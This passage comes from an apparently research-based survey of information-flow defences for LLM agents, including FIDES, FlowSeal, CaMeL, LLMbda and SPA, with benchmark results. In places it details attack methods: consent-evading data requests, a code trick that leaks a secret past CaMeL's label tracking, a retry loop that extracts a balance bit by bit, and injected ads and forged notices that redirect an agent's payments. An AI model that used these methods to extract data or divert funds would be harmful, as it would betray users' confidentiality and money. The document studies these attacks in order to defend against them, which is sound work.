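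FIDES trusts the user's messages, the models, the system prompt and the tool descriptions. It also depends on correct labels. For example, Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but somebody may have shared it more widely.

AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES, none succeeded when its policy checks were on, but 21 did when they were off, because the planner sometimes inspected hostile text and followed the instructions in it.

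AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded them, for reasons including that the benchmark had counted a call the policy had stopped, or that the attacker's goal was something the policy allowed, such as posting a message without links that every recipient was entitled to read. The exclusions are reasonable for testing whether the policy held, but the resulting count of zero doesn't mean that attackers had no influence on the agent. The policies were also looser than the two rules above, because an email could go out if it satisfied either the confidentiality rule or a version of the integrity rule that didn't cover the arguments.

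The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there were no attacks. The "single context" agent uses the same checks as FIDES but hides nothing from the planner, as in the labelled run above. The last column is the plain average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
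| GPT-4o, single context with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, single context with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Checks on a single context roughly halve the number of completed tasks. Hiding data recovers some of the loss, and more of it with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that handled variables better. Travel is the exception. Most of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks, so hiding data only makes its tasks harder.

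Current models would probably confuse variable names less often than GPT-4o and o1, which are old, but better models won't close the whole gap. With the checks off, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3 percentage points below the ordinary agent, so most of the remaining loss came from the policies. Many of the failed banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids.

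### FlowSeal

An outsider can also get private data from an agent simply by asking in the right way. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested three such requests against agents whose prompts told them to get the data owner's consent before sharing anything:

- The attacker invites the agent to fill in its section of a shared document, so that disclosure looks like ordinary teamwork.
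- The attacker gives the agent a list of true and false records and asks it to delete the false ones. The entries that remain reveal the truth, although the agent has written nothing.
- The attacker asks by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page asks the agent to write the details there.

These requests obtained 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items respectively when an elaborate prompt told the model to check identity and consent step by step. The prompt said to begin the checks when a request for information arrived, but the model often didn't recognise that these were requests for information.

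Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, moves the checks into code between the agent and its tools. It has three levels of label: protected records at the top, the agent's working memory in the middle, and outside destinations at the bottom. Every outgoing call goes through these steps:

1. The code finds the destination. If the data owner has approved it, the call goes ahead. If the owner has blocked it, the code refuses the call.
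2. For any other destination, the code looks up which protected records that destination may not receive. If there are none, the call goes ahead.
3. Otherwise, a separate language model gets those records and the proposed text, but not the conversation. It answers "safe" only if the text reveals nothing from the records.
4. If it answers "blocked", the agent may rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

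Shim and colleagues prove that no content derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised destination unless the separate model wrongly answers "safe". Their guarantee is therefore weaker than those of CaMeL and FIDES, which use ordinary code to check tool calls. In Costa and colleagues' algorithm for FIDES, the loop around the language model checks the policy before it executes a call, although Shim and colleagues claim that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the model.

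FlowSeal assumes that its tools work correctly and that the agent is honest. It also requires someone to register each sensitive record, and in one published failure the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered. Prompt injection is outside its threat model, so its results don't show how it would handle the hostile instructions in the supplier's email.

With FlowSeal in place, the three requests obtained 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% of the sensitive items. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion request obtained 34.7% against another defence and nothing against FlowSeal. Shim and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes:

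| Version | Items leaked through the shared document | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Separate model replaced by constant "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Separate model replaced by constant "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No check on outgoing calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

The second row gives the results with labels alone. FlowSeal treats all protected records as part of the agent's memory from the start, and every recipient in this test was unknown, so the code refused every message. All of FlowSeal's usefulness in the test therefore came from a separate language model deciding when to make an exception. The 1.3% in that row is odd, because the theorem rules out leaks when the separate model never answers "safe". The labels may have missed some data or some route, or the language model that scored the runs may have made mistakes.

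FlowSeal also made agents share less data when sharing was correct. In another test, where the owner was willing to consent, agents with FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with the other defences. The main reason was that agents with FlowSeal asked for consent less often.

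## Where do information-flow guarantees weaken?

Labels protect data only where the software tracks them, and only if people have chosen the right labels and exceptions. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways that secrets can escape CaMeL's tracking and presents LLMbda, a programming language for agents that prevents both.

### The line that doesn't run

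Suppose an agent must not reveal a customer's account balance to outsiders. An obvious way to leak it is a line of code that emails an outsider if the balance exceeds some threshold. CaMeL blocks that email because the condition depends on secret data. Garby and colleagues get around the block with two extra variables, in a program like this:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold:  tmp = False
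if tmp:                  rich = False
if rich:                 send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

Both variables start out public. The table follows their values and labels for a high and a low balance.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| `if balance > threshold: tmp = False` | `tmp` becomes False and secret | Nothing changes |
| `if tmp: rich = False` | Nothing changes, so `rich` stays True and public | `rich` becomes False and stays public |
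| `if rich: send_email(...)` | The email goes out | No email |

The outsider gets an email exactly when the balance is above the threshold. In that case, `rich` is still True because the line that would have set it to False did not run. CaMeL changes a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so it does not mark `rich` as secret. J. S. Fenton described this kind of implicit flow in 1974, and Denning included it in her 1976 paper.

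Analyzing both branches before the program starts would find the leak. Software that monitors only one run has to be stricter and stop the program whenever a secret condition is about to change something public. With a high balance, this program would stop at `tmp = False`, and the outsider would get no email in either case. But someone who can see whether the program finished would still learn one bit.

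An attacker would have to get code like this into the plan, which is difficult with CaMeL because its planner doesn't read untrusted content. But a guarantee that holds however the model behaves can't depend on the planner writing sensible code. Garby and colleagues also found a simpler fault in CaMeL's interpreter, which treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a fixed piece of text.

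### One bit per run

Most information-flow systems accept that a program can leak one bit by stopping. CaMeL makes this leak more dangerous because it runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. The loop has no labels, so each new attempt starts without any label from the previous one, even though the outcome of that attempt may have depended on a secret.

A program can work out a private balance by testing a different threshold on each attempt. If the balance is a whole number of pounds below 1,048,576, the first attempt can test whether it is at least 524,288, and each later attempt can halve the remaining range. Twenty attempts reveal the exact balance. CaMeL censors the error messages it carries from one attempt to the next, but nobody has proved how much information still gets through.

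### Exceptions that designers allow

FIDES permits some implicit flows by design, because it enforces explicit secrecy instead of noninterference. Suppose the assistant reads the company's price limit and calls a public tool only if the limit exceeds £10,000. If the tool takes no arguments, the confidentiality rule has no data to check, and anyone who sees the call can learn that the limit exceeds £10,000. Costa and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing and the length of network messages. Garby and colleagues warn that leaks through an agent's decisions can be efficient.

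FIDES makes an exception for untrusted answers that have only a few possible values. This limits how much text an attacker can inject, but not the consequences of the answer. An untrusted "true" or "false" does little harm if it determines which folder an email goes into, but could do a lot if it determines whether a payment is released. Garby and colleagues add that an auditor who looks at a single run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

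Useful agents need some exceptions to information-flow rules, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes two kinds. Declassification releases specified secret data, as when the company lets a supplier see an invoice's payment date. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the company might endorse an invoice number from the supplier's message after ordinary code finds it among the supplier's open invoices.

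Designers can make these exceptions narrow. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that allows each release only once, for one exact text, sender and destination. In this runtime, classifiers that judge a text's meaning can veto a release or refer it for further review, but can't approve one. By contrast, Shim and colleagues let FlowSeal's language model approve releases.

Robust declassification allows a release only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of such a policy for posting messages to a Teams channel:

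1. If the agent's context is trusted, the software allows the message.
2. Otherwise, it allows the message if every member of the channel may read the content.
3. If some members may not, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

Under this policy, an injected instruction can't trigger a release, but the model can still leak data by mistake. If it picks the wrong channel in a trusted context, step 1 allows confidential sales figures to be sent without anyone's approval.

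### Label creep

Without exceptions, a long conversation becomes steadily more restricted. If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the conversation's label and *a*<sub>i</sub> is the label of the next item to enter it, then

ℓ<sub>i+1</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> ⊔ *a*<sub>i</sub>, and therefore ℓ<sub>i</sub> ⊑ ℓ<sub>i+1</sub>.

*APPA* (2026), which presents an information-flow system for agents, notes that this process must eventually settle if there are finitely many labels. It may settle at a label that rules out nearly everything useful.

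Suppose Ana uses one session all morning. The assistant reads a message from one supplier, and the context becomes untrusted. It then reads a message from another supplier, and now only Ana may read anything it writes. The assistant can no longer reply to either supplier, even to confirm that a message arrived. Researchers call this label creep. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, calls it "taint explosion" and explains that any token in a model's input can influence any token in its output. Christodorescu and colleagues regard tracking labels precisely through a language model as an open challenge.

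Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulation with no language model to test whether dividing the work among several agents would help. In most of their tests, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. A call that introduced sensitive data gave its agent a sensitive label, which the agent kept and passed on with anything it sent. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

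Loss depended on how the agents were connected. The ideal network linked two agents directly whenever one needed the other's results. With five agents and four sensitive calls, loss was about 5 percentage points higher than the ideal in a star network, where a central agent relays messages, and about 3 points higher in a ring. Loss was lower in networks with more direct links, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss.

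Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent has its own context, but the number of connections to monitor can grow quickly, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped too. None of these approaches eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. Their metric probably overstates the practical harm, because a real policy would allow many calls in a sensitive context, such as reading another record.

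DAPLab instead proposes measuring how strongly each part of the input influenced an output, so that software could ignore very weak influences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about its sources. Either approach would limit the size of leaks rather than ban them, and such a limit does little to protect short secrets.

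### Labels that are wrong from the start

FIDES normally labels the user's message as trusted and public, and either label can be wrong. If Ana pastes in text from a stranger, as the employee did in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, FIDES treats any instructions in it as hers. She might also write, "Offer to pay in June, but agree to May if they insist." If that message is labeled public, the confidentiality rule allows the assistant to tell the supplier about May. Costa and colleagues let developers choose other labels, but the software can't determine which words Ana wrote herself or which ones she wants to keep private.

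Labels for stored data have similar problems. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label data from public repositories (stores of project files) as public and untrusted, and data from private ones as private and trusted. These labels stop an attack in which a stranger's public issue makes an agent publish private code. But if an employee has copied a customer's bug report into a private repository, the customer's words would count as trusted.

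A missing label can be just as harmful. LLMbda treats unlabelled data as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a source gives it the most permissive label. When a tool supplies no labels, Microsoft suggests labelling its results untrusted if the tool reaches the outside world and private if it requires a login. This is safer but makes label creep worse. Microsoft's experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, so far covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server.

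### Harm through permitted flows

Even with correct labels, an attacker can do harm through flows that the policy allows. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential, so their policies don't check them. A message forged to look like it came from the supplier could therefore make the assistant tell Ana that the supplier has a new bank account, without the assistant revealing anything secret or making a forbidden call.

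If Ana believes the summary and types, "Pay the invoice to the new account," she has turned an untrusted claim into a trusted instruction. Developers could check answers before showing them. Microsoft suggests that the dialogs where users approve actions could highlight where untrusted data came from, but Ana would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### How LLMbda labels a conversation

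LLMbda can't correct a bad label or a false summary, but it does track decisions and retries. An agent in LLMbda is a program, and its conversation with the model is data with a label of its own. The program controls the conversation with four operations:

- `send` adds a message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the conversation's label.
- `recv` gets a response from the model. If the response is code, the interpreter runs it under the conversation's label, so everything the code computes is at least as restricted.
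- `fork` runs part of the program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation and removes the labels that its messages had added.

A developer can build the dual-model pattern from these operations. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, and has the model read the supplier's message there. Only the answer returns to the rest of the program, and it keeps its untrusted label.

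The interpreter also keeps a program-counter label (*pc*), which combines the labels of the decisions that led to the current step. It adds a message to a conversation only if the conversation's label is at least as restrictive as *pc*. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sends the model a message saying that *x* is false and then, if a secret is true, a second message saying that *x* is true. The interpreter stops the program at the second message, because the program could otherwise query the model for *x* and the answer would reveal the secret.

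### What the theorem states

The main theorem establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. TIPNI compares two runs that differ only in data hidden from some observer, such as a customer's balance. Because the model's choices are random, the guarantee covers the probability of each result. The hidden data can affect these probabilities only by changing how often a run fails to finish. A run that the interpreter stops for breaking a policy counts as unfinished.

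Let *C* be the conversation, *e* the program, and *m* the highest label that the observer may see. The notation ∼<sub>m</sub> means "looks the same to this observer", and ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*, *e*⟧<sub>m</sub> gives the probability of each result that the observer can distinguish. The theorem states that for every *m*,

*C*<sub>0</sub> ∼<sub>m</sub> *C*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>0</sub> ∼<sub>m</sub> *e*<sub>1</sub> imply ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*<sub>0</sub>, *e*<sub>0</sub>⟧<sub>m</sub> ⌣ ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>1</sub>⟧<sub>m</sub>.

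The symbol ⌣ means "is compatible with". Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible if a third set, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every result. This is the same as requiring

Σ<sub>q</sub> max(μ(*q*), ν(*q*)) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers every result *q* of a finished run. Suppose an agent reports a payment as "paid" or "pending", and the observer may not learn the balance:

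| | Low balance | High balance, allowed | High balance, not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paid" | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| "Pending" | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Unfinished | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Sum of the larger values, compared with the low balance | | 100% | 110% |

In the third column, the high balance only stops some runs that would have reported "pending". In the last column, it makes "paid" more likely, which TIPNI forbids. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be the same for both balances.

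Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on what the observer can learn from unfinished runs. For two compatible sets of probabilities, the statistical distance (half the sum of their differences over all finished results) is at most the average probability that a run doesn't finish. In the allowed case, both are 10%.

The theorem covers only a single run. An LLMbda program can't catch its own policy violation and try again, so it avoids the retry leak in CaMeL. But a person or a script could restart the agent each time a violation stops it, and the theorem would not cover that loop.

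### A proof about a system with a random component

The theorem holds for any probabilities the model may assign to its responses, so it covers even a model that always obeys the attacker. But it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the conversation the program sends. A service that secretly remembered private data from another conversation would break this assumption.

A system with a random component can therefore have a proved security property, contrary to the blog post's argument.

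Garby and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, which Amazon's engineers also used for Cedar. The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including code the model writes during a run. Another theorem shows that the interpreter produces each result with the probability the mathematical definition assigns it. Unlike Cedar's verified model, the verified LLMbda interpreter is the program that runs.

The proofs don't cover the code that contacts the model over the network. They also treat all data sources as part of the program, so they don't cover a real bank or mail server. Developers still have to label sources correctly and put the right checks on their tools.

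LLMbda also has an `endorse` command, which changes whether data counts as trusted but not who may read it. Garby and colleagues prove that no use of this command weakens the protection of secrets, whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies. If untrusted text produces code that contains `endorse`, the command has no effect, because its result keeps the untrusted label of the context. But an earlier endorsement could have removed that label, so Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version that marks endorsed data and refuses to endorse it again.

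### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its planner first tries out its program on invented data, correcting it after each error, and then writes a final program for the real account. Unlike in CaMeL's retry loop, errors caused by real data therefore can't influence the plan. The planner may include endorsements in the final program, which it writes before the agent reads any untrusted content.

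The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed without attacks. RANDORI's policies were on in every test.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| RANDORI without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |

RANDORI did about as well as CaMeL with CaMeL's policies off, and turning those policies on cut CaMeL's score by nearly half. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. The banking results are imprecise because there are only 16 different tasks. Their 95% confidence intervals extend about 19 to 27 percentage points either side of each score. RANDORI also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its advantage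 over the fully protected CaMeL isn't due only to better tracking.

The security test of RANDORI paired each of the 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models. Two of the 1,296 runs ended in a successful attack. In 97 of the pairs, the attack was easy to defend against because it needed a tool or a file that the user's task would never involve. Both successful attacks were among the 423 runs of the other 47 pairs. The test used AgentDojo's standard attacks, so the result doesn't show how well RANDORI would withstand an adaptive attacker.

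With its policies off, CaMeL failed twice even on the easy pairs. The user had asked it to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program that matched each instruction with a tool. Although the program was fixed before the agent read the file, the attacker's text still determined the actions.

Both successful attacks on RANDORI came from the same pair of user task and attack, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program endorsed the attacker's payment details, and the payment went through. The theorem doesn't guarantee that endorsed data deserves trust, so this result doesn't contradict it.

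The policy failed because it let the planner endorse a payee from a file that an outsider could change. Without that endorsement, the check on the payee would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill. The CaMeL paper reports that the same kind of attack succeeded against its system and places it outside the threat model. A bank could allow such payments only to payees the user has approved before, but the user would then have to approve every new one.

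## What remains when the task cannot be planned in advance?

In RANDORI's banking tests, the two attacks succeeded because the user had let a file determine the payee. Other requests let data the agent hasn't yet read determine the whole action. These tasks are open-ended, meaning that nobody can fix their steps until the agent has read that data. Fixed plans, fences and integrity labels all stop untrusted content from influencing the choice of action, but an open-ended task requires that influence.

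### Two requests

Suppose Ana tells the assistant, "Summarise this email." The software can fix the plan before the assistant opens the email:

1. Read the email.
2. Have a model with no tools summarise it.
3. Show the summary to Ana.

The assistant takes these steps whatever the email contains, so a hostile sender can falsify the summary but can't make the assistant open the account file or send a message.

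Suppose Ana forwards a helpdesk ticket and writes, "Follow the instructions in this ticket." The ticket might contain a request to correct a supplier's address, or to send records of last quarter's payments to an auditor. These jobs need different tools, and the assistant can't choose them until it reads the ticket.

If untrusted ticket text must never influence the assistant's actions, the assistant has to take the same actions on every ticket. But when two tickets legitimately ask for different things, it has to act differently on them to do its job. No design can meet both requirements, so the company has to endorse some of the ticket's influence.

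The company can still narrow that exception. It could let a ticket trigger only a few reversible actions, or give the assistant only the rights of the ticket's author, as in the rule David C passed on. If Ben wrote the ticket, the assistant could do only what Ben could do himself. But if Ben had pasted a stranger's text into the ticket, the assistant could also use Ben's rights to follow instructions in that text.

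Confidentiality rules work better because they don't depend on how an action was chosen. If only Ana and Ben may read the account file, the software can refuse to send it to an outsider even when instructions in a hostile ticket have determined every step. The same rule would block the auditor's genuine request unless the file was declassified.

Many requests fall between these two. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much the user specifies. A fully specified request gives the action and its details, such as "pay £480 to this account". A "param-open" request names the action but leaves details to a document, such as "pay this invoice". An "action-open" request leaves the action to the document.

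Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with an adaptive attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only how often each injected text succeeds. The filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. The attacker weakened four of the five apparently strong defences in that comparison, but not Progent.

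Attack success also depended on the type of request. On tasks from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, the attack success rate reached 77.8% for action-open requests. For fully specified requests, it was at most 25.4% in the software-project tasks and 15.3% in the shopping tasks, though a third group of everyday tasks showed no such pattern. Ma and colleagues note that people typically delegate details, which makes the safest requests less common.

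### Tools that contain many actions

Bhattarai and Vu's gate excludes free-form commands, but a programming agent can hardly work without a shell, the program that executes typed commands. The shell alone lets the agent read and delete files, install software and contact servers.

Rules about which commands the shell may run don't reliably limit what it can do. Suppose the checker permits only the command that runs a project's tests. The tests are programs, and the agent's job includes editing them, so it can put any instructions into a test and run them without changing the text of the permitted command.

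A sandbox can limit which folders and servers the model can reach, but if it lets the model make useful edits to a file, it also lets the model sabotage that file.

Agents that control a browser through clicks and keystrokes raise a similar problem, because a click at the same point on the screen can turn a page or confirm a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore consider rules about clicks meaningless. They describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks the requests the browser sends to websites. Posting a comment, for example, produces a recognisable request whichever clicks led to it. The approach depends on website developers supplying information about their sites, and nobody has a reliable way to derive the right rules from a user's instructions.

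Even a clear request may not show whether its contents are safe to send. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which a user asks an agent to upload a file to GitHub, and the agent doesn't notice that the file contains a secret key. The command and the destination are both what the user asked for. The paper's rule for this case has a language model check the file for keys. The software always runs this check, but the model's answer may be wrong.

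### Tests on tasks that change along the way

Most of the evidence on Progent and CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, where a planner can usually foresee every step. If the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the planner can list both steps in advance, reading the file and then sending the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works, and they built a benchmark in which all 60 tasks do.

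The tasks involve shopping, software projects on GitHub, and everyday jobs such as paying bills. They take 7.1 steps on average and give the agent about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Pairing the tasks with 28 attack goals gives 560 security cases.

Every task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. At checkout, a shop may tell the agent to fetch a one-time code from the user's inbox, or GitHub may reject an upload until the agent has downloaded other people's changes. An agent that ignores all such instructions can't finish the task. The attacker's instructions appear only where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as in an advertisement.

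This table gives the share of tasks completed without attacks, and the attack success rate for the benchmark's standard attack:

| Model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, Progent | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 0% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
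| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

CaMeL completed no task with any of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried, because its program couldn't respond to what the agent found. No attack succeeded against it either, but that is weak evidence of security because the agent couldn't do the tasks. Progent can change its policy during a task, but with so many tools it often assigned the wrong permissions. These mistakes accumulated over a long task until it had blocked nearly every useful tool.

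Another design, DRIFT, starts from a plan and has a validator decide whether to permit departures from it. With GPT-4o, it completed 30.0% of the tasks and let 0.8% of the attacks succeed. Allowing departures recovers some usefulness but makes the protection depend on the validator's judgement. Filters did no better, because they confused helpful instructions with hostile ones. One filter, PIGuard, reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed to 10.0%.

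CaMeL could still be useful to a company despite its score of zero, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. If a share *q* of the company's work is open-ended and CaMeL completes 77% of the rest, as it did on AgentDojo, it would complete about 0.77(1 − *q*) of all the work, or 54% when *q* is 30%. Nobody has measured *q* for ordinary office work.

Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Letting users approve unexpected steps might have helped the agents complete more tasks, at the risk of approval fatigue.

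With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 0.9% to 0.2% but lowered usefulness by 55 percentage points. The reduction seems too small to justify the loss, but the attacks were simple, and Li and colleagues consider them weak against recent models. Their own adaptive attack raised the success rate without a defense to 3.0%, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

### Checking where each value came from

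Summers and colleagues report much better results on AgentDyn by checking each action just before the agent takes it. Their software records everything the agent reads and does in database tables. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks which records its arguments came from. If the call breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and a list of acceptable sources, then tries again.

In one task, a user wants to buy another T-shirt like the last one. The agent opens the inbox to find a checkout code, and an injected advertisement there contains an instruction to buy diet pills. The rule requires the product number to match a T-shirt in the user's order history, so the software blocks the agent from adding the pills to the basket. The agent is still allowed to read the inbox and use the code, although the user mentioned neither.

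With these checks, no attack on AgentDyn succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence. Across four benchmarks, attack success rates fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

The rules account for much of this success. Summers and colleagues wrote some by hand for individual tasks, had a language model draft the others from those examples, and checked the drafts. A company would need equally good rules for requests it had never seen. The method also works best when someone can name the right source in advance, such as order history for a repeat purchase. A request to "do what this ticket asks" has no source other than the ticket.

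Rules that cover only hostile instructions would miss false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports AgentDojo tests in which the attacker supplied false data instead of instructions. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 22.2%. The rate was 23.1% for CaMeL with its normal policies and zero for a strict version that also tracked implicit flows. Policies as complete as these are much harder to write for real work than for a benchmark.

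### Attacks that wait in memory

An assistant that remembers earlier work can read hostile text one day and act on it another. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains a hostile instruction and the attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the planner never reads it, a sensible plan can still send the money to the attacker's account.

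SPA handles each request as follows:

1. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. It gets descriptions of stored results, such as "invoice with amount and payee", but never their contents.
2. Ordinary code carries confidentiality and integrity labels through every branch of the plan, and rejects the plan if any flow breaks a rule.
3. An interpreter runs the approved plan without changing it.
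4. The software stores each result with its label and a description that the planner wrote before the result existed.

The plan retrieves the invoice, which is labeled untrusted. The payment tool requires trusted input, so the software rejects the plan. It doesn't send the plan back for revision, which avoids a retry loop like the one that leaked data in CaMeL.

To test memory, Girrens and Wang divided each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, with later requests depending on earlier results. They call this version AgentDojo-MQ. The attacker's text is present from the start of each series. Each setting below had 949 attack runs, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano as planner:

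| Version of SPA | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo-MQ: tasks | AgentDojo-MQ: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner reads stored contents, no label checks | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Contents hidden, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Contents hidden, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored contents reduced performance only slightly. Without label checks, later plans retrieved the right earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where one was available. The label checks reduced performance far more, because they stopped about 45% of the runs on AgentDojo-MQ. Most of the rejected plans passed something from an outside source to a tool that required trusted input. Legitimate tasks often require this.

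The remaining 0.2% of attacks is about two runs, and the benchmark's scoring may account for all of them, since Girrens and Wang report two successes in which the software had already rejected the plan. But the attack hardly tested memory, since only 0.6% of attempts succeeded even when the planner could read everything in storage. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they still need attacks designed to wait for a later request.

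SPA also does not solve the problem of open-ended tasks. If Ana has the assistant store a ticket on Monday and writes "now do what it asks" on Tuesday, the planner's only information is that it has a ticket.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

Long sessions create another kind of memory. As a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and then continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. In every case, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

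This matters for a checker such as Progent, which derives its policy from the user's latest message. In one example, a user asks about spending in March, and a transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment. After compaction, the summary lists the payment as unfinished, and a new policy based on the summary permits it.

Progent normally writes an initial policy once per session. Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request, because an agent with a fixed policy completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when the policy could change. A longer session therefore needs new permissions, which the software has to derive from some text.

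Recent models usually notice injected instructions when they write summaries. Two of them flagged the instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged false data. In another test, a user gives the agent their landlord's bank account and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and lists a different account, but it contains no instruction. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while policies based on the user's own words never did.

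Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that a policy accepts a detail from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system has only the text to go on, then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>),

where *P*<sub>L</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If it is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine account numbers, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates a genuine notice perfectly, the distance is zero and the system accepts both equally often.

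Their remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary. The policy writer gets only the user's messages, which the software marks with a cryptographic tag when they arrive and copies unchanged through each compaction. Before releasing the messages, a gate checks that none is missing, altered or out of order. If this check fails, the new policy permits nothing.

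In 40 test sessions without the gate, 7 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 tasks. With the gate, and with the summary moved out of the user's position in the conversation, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. The agent completed 27 tasks when the software didn't compact the session.

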